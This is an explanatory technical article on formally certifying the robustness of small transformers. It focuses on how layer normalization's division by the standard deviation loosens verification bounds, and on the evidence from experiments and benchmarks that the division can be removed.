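# Architectural changes that make transformers easier to verify

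## What is a transformer certificate, and which operations make it hard to obtain?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch, and mixes information between them with an operation called attention. Large language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers. As with other neural networks, a very small change to a transformer's input can abruptly change its output, and an attacker can search for such changes. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that no such changes exist. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only the inputs that someone tried.

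A proof needs a precisely stated property. Nobody can formally define which pictures show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. But we can easily state formally that a small change to a picture must not change its label. This property is called robustness, and most work on verifying transformers focuses on it.

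Existing proofs are for very small models. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their method on transformers with one to three attention layers. They attributed this limit to current verification techniques and their graphics cards. One response is to build better verifiers, and another is to change the transformer itself by removing or replacing the operations that make the proofs fail.

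### The robustness question

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write F_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, and c for the predicted class. The margin is F_c(x) minus the highest score of any other class. Now fix a radius ε and consider every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. These inputs form a ball around x, and the robustness question is whether

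F_c(x′) − F_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the ball and every other class j.

A certificate is a proof that the answer is yes, and a verifier is a program that looks for one. In practice, the verifier computes a lower bound on the difference over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the certificate is complete. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, because the bound may be lower than the true minimum. Running the verifier repeatedly with different values of ε gives the certified radius, which is the largest ε for which it finds a proof. Huang and colleagues needed about 15 runs per input for this search.

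*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certified radii may be tiny. A certificate also does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, since a network that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong throughout the ball. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

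The inputs in the ball depend on the data and on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. For images, the coordinates are pixel intensities. If these run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.01 contains every image in which each pixel has shifted by at most one percent of the range, even if all the pixels shift at once. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) certifies attention models on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs).

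Text has no such natural ball, because words are discrete. A transformer first turns each word into a vector, its embedding, so the ball is usually placed around the embedding. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, lets the embeddings at one or two positions in a sentence move within a radius ε and holds the rest fixed. Almost all points in such a ball correspond to no word. The certificate does cover any synonym whose embedding falls inside the ball, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) presents this as its main practical benefit. But a small certified radius may cover no actual substitution, and the ball never includes inserted or deleted words. Distance can instead be measured in character edits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*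 (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes a method that certifies text classifiers under this measure, but those classifiers are convolutional networks, not transformers.

### Inside one transformer block

A transformer stacks many copies of the same block. Each block receives one vector per token (a word fragment or image patch) and returns one vector per token. The order of the steps within a block varies between models. In the version below, normalization comes first.

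| Step | What the block computes | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Subtracts the mean of a token's vector, then divides by its standard deviation | Affine, then squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product |
| Projections | A query q, a key k and a value v for each token, each a matrix times the token's vector | Affine |
| Scores | q_i · k_j / √d for every pair of tokens i and j, where d is the length of the query vector | Products of two uncertain quantities |
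| Softmax | exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens, which gives positive weights that add up to 1 | Exponential, reciprocal, then a product |
| Weighted sum | The values v_j, multiplied by their weights and added up | Products of two uncertain quantities |
| Feed-forward layer | A matrix, a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), another matrix | Affine and one-variable nonlinear |
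| Residual addition | The input of a sub-layer plus its output | Affine |

The standard method for finding certificates is bound propagation. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron, layer by layer, and these bounds hold for every input in the ball. Most current verifiers use bounds that are linear functions of earlier neurons. An affine operation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns a linear function into another linear function, so the verifier can carry these bounds through it without loosening them.

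A nonlinear function of one variable needs a relaxation, a simpler function that provably lies above or below it. For ReLU on an input between −1 and 3, Shi and colleagues use the line through the endpoints (−1, 0) and (3, 3) as the upper bound and the line y = x as the lower bound. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.75. If the input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the relaxation is exact because ReLU is linear there. The exponential function has a chord as its upper bound and a tangent as its lower bound. The tangent must stay positive over the whole interval because softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and the quotient would be unbounded if the denominator's lower bound reached zero.

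The remaining operations are products and quotients in which both quantities vary over the ball, which Shi and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. Plain feed-forward networks do not have it because every product in them has a fixed weight on one side. Transformers have it in the attention scores, the softmax, the weighted sum, and layer normalization. The division in layer normalization loosened the bounds so much that Shi and colleagues removed it from the models in their main experiments.

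How hard an operation is to certify depends partly on the verifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes sets of inputs with polynomials instead of linear bounds, which makes the query-key product exact if no layer normalization comes before it, as in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. GPT-2 normalizes first, which adds a term. Softmax, layer normalization and the feed-forward nonlinearity still need relaxation.

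### A product of two intervals

Suppose one coordinate x of a query lies between 1 and 3, and the matching coordinate y of a key lies between 2 and 4. Their product lies between 2 and 12, and both extremes are attainable. Problems arise when a later step combines the product with another term that depends on the same key. For example, if the network then computes xy − 2y, the result equals y(x − 2), so its true range is from −4 to 4.

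A verifier that has stored only intervals must subtract [4, 8] from [2, 12] and arrives at [−6, 8]. The connection between the two terms is gone. Linear bounds preserve part of it. For a product, Shi and colleagues derive the bounds

2x + y − 2 ≤ xy ≤ 4x + y − 4

on this particular rectangle. Subtracting 2y from each side and taking the extremes gives [−4, 6]: exact below, too high by 2 above.

Huang and colleagues calculate that the gap between the product and either of these bounds, averaged over the rectangle, equals the half-width of the x interval times the half-width of the y interval, which here is 1 × 1 = 1. Shi and colleagues proved that no other linear bound has a smaller average gap. Huang and colleagues object that a certificate depends on the gap at the worst input in the ball, not the average, and they make the bounds somewhat tighter by tuning them to the input at hand.

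The rule also explains why depth loosens the bounds so much. Suppose the next layer multiplies two quantities like the one above. With the true range [−4, 4], both half-widths would be 4 and the average gap 16. With the range from the linear bounds, [−4, 6], the half-widths are 5 and the gap is 25. With plain intervals, they are 7 and the gap is 49. The range from the linear bounds is only 25 percent too wide, but it makes the gap 56 percent too large, and that error carries into the layer after. Attention loosens the bounds further because each score is a sum of many such products, one per coordinate of the query, and because each output depends on every token. Even if only one input word may vary, all positions vary from the second layer on.

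Shi and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers of Yelp reviews. They perturbed one word embedding at a time under the ℓ2 norm and averaged the results over ten test sentences. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the prediction. The distance to that word is an upper limit on any valid radius.

| Attention layers | Certified radius, plain intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that changes the prediction | Linear bounds as share of that distance |
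|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

As depth increases, the certified radius under linear bounds falls by a factor of almost seven, while the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes and clean accuracy stays at about 91.5 percent. Most of that decline probably comes from looseness in the proof rather than fragility in the network. The table can't confirm this, because some point in the ball that corresponds to no word might change the prediction while being closer than any real word that does. The decline was less steep when Huang and colleagues applied the same type of linear bounds to newly trained Yelp models, where the average radius went from 0.31 to 0.21 to 0.13.

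### Three routes to a certificate

The first route is bound propagation, which substitutes the bounds of each layer into those of the next until it has a lower bound on F_c − F_j that is a linear function a·x′ + b of the input alone. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, the smallest value of that function is a·x + b − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. (For balls in other norms, only the norm on a changes.) If this value is positive for every rival class j, the certificate holds.

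The verifier can make the substitutions from the output back to the input, which gives tighter bounds, or from the input forward, which takes less computation. Shi and colleagues go forward through attention and backward through everything else. On a reduced version of one of their Yelp models, this took 26 seconds and gave a certified radius of 0.946. Going backward throughout took 140 seconds and gave 0.947, while going forward throughout took 12 seconds and gave only 0.599.

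Exact solvers are a second approach. They encode the network and the ball as a system of constraints and search it exhaustively, without relaxation, so given enough time they either prove the property or return a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks, so the running time of every known exact method can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Transformers add a more basic obstacle because their exponentials and products of variables do not fit the linear constraints that these solvers handle best.

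The third route ignores individual neurons and asks only how sensitive the network is. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ changes the vector of scores by some vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. The difference between the scores of class c and class j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the margin can shrink by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. It stays positive as long as

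‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2 / 14.14, or about 0.14. Luo and colleagues show that for other norms √2 becomes 2^(1 − 1/p), so the factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, and no other deterministic method needs so little computation.

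L is hard to find. Nobody can compute the exact constant of a large network, so people bound it using the constants of its parts. When one function follows another, their constants multiply. The constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, that of ReLU is 1, and that of softmax by itself is 1/2 (some earlier papers gave 1). When a network adds two functions, their constants add. A residual connection computes x + g(x), and since the identity has constant 1, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L_g, where L_g is the constant of the branch g.

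Residual addition does not loosen the bounds in linear bound propagation, but it can greatly loosen a Lipschitz bound. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual additions, two per block. If every branch had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole stack would be 2 to the power 24, almost 17 million, and a margin of 2 would certify a radius of less than a ten-millionth. If every branch had a constant of 0.1, the bound would be 1.1 to the power 24, just under 10, and the same margin would certify a radius of about 0.14.

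Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants also assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as far as it can, which rarely happens. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, for a convolutional image classifier trained in the ordinary way, the resulting bound was about 40 times larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Other sources of looseness were small by comparison. Using the constant near the given input instead of the constant for all inputs would have tightened the bound by only a factor of 1.13. They addressed the problem by training the network to keep the bound small. Multiplying constants gives no finite bound for a transformer with dot-product attention, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

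### What counts as an improvement

An architectural change should be judged on two quantities. The first is how much it tightens the certificate, measured by the increase in certified radius on the same inputs or in certified accuracy at the same ε. A transformer with different normalization or attention is a different function after training, so its certified radius may grow because the verifier loses less precision or because the network itself is less sensitive. Comparing the radius with the smallest successful perturbation that an attack can find, as in the Yelp table, helps distinguish these causes.

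The other quantity is the clean accuracy lost through the change. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if training requires a large enough certified radius, the best solution is a constant function, which assigns the same label to every input and so has an infinite certified radius.

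## What is gained when layer normalization no longer divides by the standard deviation?

Layer normalization takes the vector x of one token, with d coordinates, and brings it to a standard scale. It computes the mean μ of the coordinates and their standard deviation σ, and returns

w(x − μ)/σ + b, where σ = √((1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)² + ε_s).

The gain w and the bias b each hold one learned number per coordinate. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide for people who prove theorems about transformers, describes ε_s as a small constant for numerical stability. It keeps σ above zero when all coordinates are equal. In 2020, Shi and colleagues replaced this with

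w(x − μ) + b,

which is variance-free normalization. The mean is 1/d times the sum of the coordinates, so subtracting it amounts to multiplying x by a fixed matrix. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, write this matrix out as the identity minus 1/d times the matrix of all ones. For d = 4 it has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. The gain and the bias keep the operation affine. The upper and lower linear bounds therefore coincide, and the verifier loses no precision at this layer.

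### How the division makes the bounds explode

The verifier of Shi and colleagues has no single relaxation for the standard formula. It breaks the formula into steps and relaxes them one at a time:

1. Subtract the mean (affine, so exact).
2. Square each centred coordinate x_i − μ. The square is convex, so a chord lies above it and a tangent below it.
3. Average the squares and add ε_s (affine).
4. Take the square root to get σ. The root is concave, so the chord lies below and the tangent above.
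5. Take the reciprocal 1/σ, again with a chord above and a tangent below.
6. Multiply 1/σ by the centred coordinate, a product of two uncertain quantities.

The problem starts at step 2. Step 4 needs an input that is never negative, so Shi and colleagues accept only tangents that stay at or above zero over the whole range. If a centred coordinate lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the tangent at 0.5 qualifies and is very accurate. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, the tangent at 0.5 falls below zero at the left end, so the verifier must use a flatter one. Once the range includes zero, the only tangent left is the horizontal line at height zero, so the verifier uses 0 as the lower bound on the square over the whole range, even where the coordinate is large.

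When this happens to every coordinate, the lower bound on σ falls to √ε_s. The upper bound on 1/σ then rises to 1/√ε_s, and step 6 multiplies that by the largest value the centred coordinate can take.

If four centred coordinates are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with ε_s = 0.00001, w = 1 and b = 0, the standard deviation σ is 0.5 and the output is 1, −1, 1, −1. If the verifier can bound each centred coordinate only to within ±0.6, the first lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so its square lies between 0 and 1.21, as do the other three squares. σ then lies between 0.00316 and 1.1, and 1/σ between 0.91 and 316. The upper bound on the first output is therefore 1.1 × 316, or about 348.

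No output can exceed √3, about 1.73. Centred coordinates add up to zero, so if one equals c, the other three add up to −c. The sum of their squares is smallest when each equals −c/3. The variance is therefore at least (c² + 3 · c²/9)/4 = c²/3, and dividing c by the square root of the variance gives at most √3. (With d coordinates the limit is √(d − 1).) So the bound is about 200 times too high. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller uncertainties, using plain intervals.

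| Uncertainty of each centred coordinate | Lower bound on σ | Upper bound on the first output | True maximum of the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| ±0.3 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.47 |
| ±0.4 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 1.57 |
| ±0.49 | 0.010 | 94 | 1.63 |
| ±0.5 | 0.003 | 316 | 1.63 |
| ±0.6 | 0.003 | 348 | 1.73 |

The bound is usable at small uncertainties, then becomes worthless within a narrow band just before the ranges reach zero. How loose it gets depends on the smoothing constant. With ε_s = 10⁻¹², the last entry would be 1.1 million. Variance-free normalization has no such threshold. At ±0.6, the exact range of its first output is −0.1 to 1.1.

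Linear bounds are also loose here. The upper bound on 1/σ is the chord joining the curve's values at the smallest and largest σ, which are 0.00316 and 1.1. At σ = 0.5, the value for the unperturbed vector, the chord gives 173, but the true reciprocal is 2.

A verifier could also cap the magnitude of every output at √(d − 1), since that limit always holds. The cap would help a lot in this toy example. But the models of Shi and colleagues have 256 coordinates per token, so the cap would be about 16, while a typical normalized coordinate has a magnitude of about 1. Ranges of ±16 on every coordinate would still make the bounds on the products in the next attention layer too loose to be useful.

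### Relaxation error and real steepness

In the four-coordinate example, the verifier's minimum σ of 0.00316 is correct, because the uncertainty of ±0.6 includes the case where all four centred coordinates are zero. The error occurs in step 6, which pairs this σ with a numerator of 1.1, although the numerator is zero in that case. This happens because the verifier no longer tracks how the numerator and σ are related.

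In higher dimensions, the lower bound on σ can be far too low. Suppose that a token has 256 centred coordinates, each equal to a or −a, so that σ is a, and that the vector can move within an ℓ2 ball whose radius is just above a. Any single coordinate could take up all of that movement, so each coordinate's range includes zero, and the lower bound on σ drops to √ε_s. But the centred vector has length 16a, and a movement of length a leaves it at least 15a long, so the true σ never falls below about 0.94a. The radius would have to be 16a before σ could reach its minimum. Real embeddings have coordinates of unequal size, so the ranges of the small ones include zero first and the lower bound declines more gradually as the radius grows, but treating the coordinates separately still makes it too low.

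Even with a perfect verifier, the layer would still be steep where σ is small, which happens near vectors whose coordinates are all equal. This is because the layer divides a small change to x by σ when the change leaves σ the same. For example, flipping all the signs of the vector (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001) moves the input by 0.004. With the smoothing constant ε_s = 0.00001, the output moves by about 1.21, which is about 300 times as far. The largest possible factor is 1/√ε_s, or about 316, and without the smoothing constant there would be no finite limit. *The Transformer Cookbook* mentions this effect on Lipschitz continuity as one reason why layer normalization changes what theorists can prove about a transformer.

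The two numbers are easy to confuse because 348 is 1.1 times 316. The 348 is an upper bound on an output that never exceeds 1.73, and a better analysis could remove that error. The 316 is the layer's true Lipschitz constant (for w = 1), so no analysis over all inputs can lower it. How much this steepness matters depends on how the model is certified. Bound propagation covers only a ball around one input, so the steepness is irrelevant if no vector in that ball comes near a constant vector. A global Lipschitz bound has to include it, and for the three normalizations in the one-layer models of Shi and colleagues, the product is 316³, or about 32 million.

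Subtracting the mean is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The Lipschitz constant of variance-free normalization is therefore the largest absolute entry of the scale vector w. Removing the division eliminates both the relaxation error and the steepness it causes, which is why networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant also use this kind of normalization. LipsFormer, a transformer of this type, uses a close variant called CenterNorm.

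The division does help robustness in some ways, though. Where σ is above 1, it shrinks perturbations instead of amplifying them. It also limits the length of the normalized vector, before gain and bias, to √d, whatever the earlier layers produce. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it has one over any bounded set, and standard normalization keeps attention's inputs in such a set. A model without the division has to control the size of its vectors in some other way.

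### The experiment of 2020

Shi and colleagues tested the change in an appendix to their paper. They trained small transformers from scratch to tell positive from negative text, using either Yelp reviews or sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of movie reviews. The models had one or two layers with four attention heads each. For each dataset and depth, the researchers compared standard normalization, variance-free normalization, and no normalization. In the versions with normalization, it was applied once after the embedding and twice in every layer.

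The measurement was the one behind the Yelp table in the previous section, with one perturbed embedding at a time and ten test sentences of at most 32 tokens. The distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction again serves as the upper limit on any valid radius. These are the ℓ2 results:

| Data, layers | Normalization | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Distance to nearest word that changes the prediction | Radius as share of that distance |
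|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.384 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 | Variance-free | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.507 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 | Variance-free | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.042 | 15% |
| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.630 | 0.082% |
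| SST, 1 | Variance-free | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 1 | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.628 | 71% |
| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.649 | 0.017% |
| SST, 2 | Variance-free | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 2 | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.610 | 50% |

Certificates are practically useless with standard normalization. Removing the division by the standard deviation raises the certified radius of a one-layer Yelp model from 0.13 to 48 percent of the upper limit. The same model also improves greatly under other norms, from 0.011 to 13 percent under ℓ1 and from 0.17 to 27 percent under ℓ∞.

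Any loss of accuracy is small. On SST the modified models did slightly better, by 0.2 points with one layer and 1.0 with two, but the test set has only 1,821 sentences and a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so neither difference is good evidence of an improvement. Yelp has 38,000 test reviews and a sampling error of about 0.14 points, so the two-layer model's loss of 0.5 points there is probably not due to sampling error, although retraining the same model with another random seed might shift the result by a similar amount.

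The share still declines with depth after the division is removed, as the previous section showed for the variance-free Yelp models. On SST the decline is slower, from 69 percent with one layer to 50 percent with two and 29 percent with three. Those losses come from attention and the feed-forward layers, since the normalization is now exact. There is no three-layer model with standard normalization for comparison.

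### Why the radii are not comparable

The certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model rose by a factor of 25, from 0.019 to 0.483. As a share of the upper limit, it rose by a factor of more than 350, because the upper limit itself fell from 15.4 to 1.0. Taken at face value, that fall would mean that the modification, while making the network easier to certify, also made it 15 times less robust to word substitutions.

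The more likely explanation is a difference in units. In the standard models, the first operation after the embedding is a normalization that divides by σ. Multiplying every embedding by 10, including those that encode position, would also multiply σ by 10, so the predictions would stay the same apart from the tiny effect of ε_s. But the distance between any two words would be ten times larger, and so would every certified radius. The size of the embeddings in such a model is therefore arbitrary, because it depends on things like the initial values and the optimizer rather than on the training data.

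This freedom allows the models to be compared on the same scale. Dividing the standard model's embeddings by 15.3 would barely change its predictions and would reduce the distance to the nearest harmful word to 1.0, the same as in the variance-free model. The certified radius would shrink by the same factor, from 0.019 to about 0.0012, compared with 0.483 in the variance-free model. The shares in the last column express this comparison.

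Variance-free models still have some of this ambiguity. Multiplying the embeddings by 10 and dividing the gain w of the first normalization by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but both must change together, whereas in the standard model the embeddings can be rescaled alone. Certified radii in embedding space can therefore be compared across models only if each is given relative to some reference scale from the same model.

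The distance to the nearest harmful word is a convenient yardstick because it scales with the embeddings, but it takes into account only points that correspond to words. A much smaller movement, to a point between words, might already change the prediction. This weakness may matter more for the standard models. In the one-layer standard Yelp model, the distance is 15.1 at the most sensitive position of a sentence and 15.4 on average over positions, compared with 0.70 and 1.01 in the variance-free model. The small variation in the standard model would fit an embedding in which nearly all words are about equally far from each other. The nearest harmful word would then be hardly closer than any other word, and the distance to it would be a poor measure of how far the embedding can move safely.

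If so, the true safe radius of the standard models could be well below 15, and 0.13 percent would overstate how loose their certificates are. An attack that searches the embedding space directly would have settled this, but Shi and colleagues did not report one. The exact size of the gain therefore remains uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that the gain is large, since the explosion of the bounds follows from the formulas and all four comparisons agree.

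Those figures also suggest that the first normalization is harmless at a radius of 0.019. If words are about 15 apart in a space of 256 dimensions, their coordinates typically differ by about 1, so a perturbation that small can push only the few coordinates already very close to the mean across zero. The explosion more likely happens at the normalizations after attention, because the relaxations in attention have already widened the ranges that reach them.

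Models without any normalization did about as well as the variance-free ones in the experiment. In every pair, their certified shares differed by at most two percentage points and their accuracies by at most 0.2. The entire improvement therefore came from omitting the division. Subtracting the mean and applying a learned gain and bias had no visible benefit in networks this shallow.

### From experiment to convention

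Later work on verification often starts from the modified models of Shi and colleagues, which omit the division by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues used the same experimental setup in 2026 and did not mention normalization in their main text. Their models probably omit the division too, because their radii on Yelp are of the same order as the 2020 radii for models without it.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026) introduces BuFFeT, a verifier that tightens the bounds on products in attention, and evaluates it on ten models. Eight of these are transformers with one, two, three or six layers whose layer normalization does not divide by the standard deviation. Their accuracy is between 82.3 and 83.2 percent on SST and between 91.2 and 91.4 percent on Yelp. These results extend the evidence on accuracy to six layers, but only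 weakly, because extra layers help little on these tasks. The six-layer models are only 0.5 points more accurate than the one-layer models on SST and 0.2 points more accurate on Yelp. A task on which deep networks do much better than shallow ones would be a stronger test of whether the division is needed.

The other two models are versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer language model distilled from the larger BERT. The paper lists them separately and does not state how they normalize. BERT and its descendants ordinarily use standard layer normalization, so if these two models are unmodified, they are the only ones in the evaluation that keep the division. But the paper's appendix on relaxations covers affine maps, ReLU, products and softmax, but not the square or square root that the division would require. TinyBERT's accuracy on SST is also only 80.9 percent, lower than the one-layer model's.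 That is surprising for a distilled language model, and a changed normalization is one of several possible reasons. This matters because TinyBERT is the evaluation's example of a model used in practice, and a certificate for a version without the division would not apply to the model that people download.

Shao and colleagues use the same substitution in one of the systems they certify, a vision transformer that reads text in photographs, such as number plates. The model has five layers and about 700,000 parameters, and its normalization only subtracts the mean. For each of six datasets, they took the first 200 images that the model read correctly and let every pixel vary by up to 0.001. They certified between 95.5 and 98.5 percent of these images, depending on the dataset, and between 41 and 74.5 percent when pixels could vary by up to 0.005. They varied the network's depth, its training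 and the softmax relaxation, but not the normalization, so it is unclear how much the missing division contributed to these results.

Batch normalization also avoids dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Since *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the annual competition's benchmarks have included two small vision transformers that use it instead of layer normalization. During training, batch normalization subtracts each coordinate's mean across a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. After training, it uses fixed, stored values for both. The layer is therefore affine in the finished network, which is what a verifier examines, and bounds pass through it exactly. Unlike variance-free normalization, batch normalization still rescales its input, but it can't adapt the scale to each token.

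According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the two transformers have two and three layers and classify CIFAR-10 images with a clean accuracy of 59.78 and 62.21 percent. That is far below what ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers achieve. Batch normalization need not be the cause, since the models have fewer than 80,000 parameters and went through adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy. The competition report gives no results for the same models with layer normalization. (Two other benchmarks in the competition also contain vision transformers, and their descriptions do not mention normalization.)

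The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark to encourage verification methods for complicated architectures and more general nonlinear functions. It tests attention and softmax, but a verifier can do very well on it without any method for bounding a division by σ. The same is true of the variance-free text models. Progress on these models carries over to a standard transformer only if someone also finds a way to bound the division or retrains the transformer without it. Deleting the division from a trained model is not enough, because all the later weights are adjusted to vectors of normalized size.

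## Can large transformers work without dividing by the standard deviation?

The transformers that became much easier to certify without the division had one to six layers. Most of the evidence on larger models comes from researchers with other aims. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the division from language models to make them easier to interpret. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, wanted a simpler and faster layer, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, wanted one that made models more accurate. None of these three papers computed certificates.

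Large transformers work without the division if developers phase it out after training or replace it with a bounded function. So far, the first method has worked in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and the second in models with up to 70 billion. Leaving the division out from the start, as in the small verification models, has failed on 12-layer image classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

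### What the division does for training

Every block adds its output to the vector it received, so the vectors tend to grow with depth. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that the normalized vector always lies on an ellipsoid determined by the gain and bias. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps the growth out of the inputs to the layers that follow.

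The division also keeps gradients usable. Training computes how to change each weight by passing a gradient back from the output through every layer, and each normalization layer divides this gradient by σ. Deep in the network σ is large, so each block alters the gradient only slightly. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) derives how fast the mean squared gradient grows with depth when the weights are still random. For the usual starting weights of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, the formulas imply that going from 12 to 48 blocks multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 2.5 if the model has layer normalization. Without normalization, every block multiplies it by about 1.19, so the extra 36 blocks multiply it by roughly 500.

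In experiments, the division has been hard to omit. Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer in two vision transformers with a learned scale and shift, which differs from variance-free normalization only in that it does not subtract the mean. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the models reached 58.5 and 61.0 percent accuracy and then diverged. Training also failed when Chen and colleagues used a linear function.

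However, other safeguards can replace the division. Zhu and colleagues also tested σReparam, which trains without normalization layers and controls the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Its accuracy was 82.5 percent on ViT-Base, compared with 82.3 percent for layer normalization, and 83.0 percent on ViT-Large, compared with 83.1 percent. Two methods that only adjust the starting weights lost 5 to 8 points. σReparam looks attractive for verification because it leaves no normalization layer to relax. Language models with a constrained Lipschitz constant rely on a similar idea.

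### Phasing the division out of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, and the largest, XL, has 1.5 billion and 48. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned these models, which means that they continued the training for a short time, and replaced the normalization layers one by one with

w(x − μ)/σ_avg + b.

Here σ_avg is the average standard deviation over many tokens, which they froze as a constant when they replaced the layer. The new layer is variance-free normalization with gain w/σ_avg. They first replaced the layers before the feed-forward parts, then those before attention, and finally the one before the output. After each replacement they trained until the loss had settled. They also penalized differences between tokens' standard deviations, so that one constant would suit all tokens. The process took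 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for XL.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) removed the division from all layers together. They replaced each normalization layer with a weighted mix of standard normalization and a fixed affine map, and smoothly lowered the weight on standard normalization from 1 to 0. The table shows the loss on web text for both methods, compared with models that had ordinary fine-tuning and kept their normalization.

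| GPT-2 size | Loss with normalization | Increase, removed one by one | Increase, removed together | Increase, removed together except the final one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Large | 2.624 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| XL | 2.480 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |

An increase of 0.067 means that the model gives the correct next token about 6.5 percent less probability on average (a geometric mean), and an increase of 0.014 means 1.4 percent less. The increases are small but seem to be real, since Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not eliminate them. They show no clear trend with model size.

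Removing every normalization layer at once damaged the model beyond repair. Even with gradual removal, gradients sometimes exploded, most often at the normalization layers that feed the attention values, and some runs never recovered. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for larger models. Tuning Large and XL took a lot of compute.

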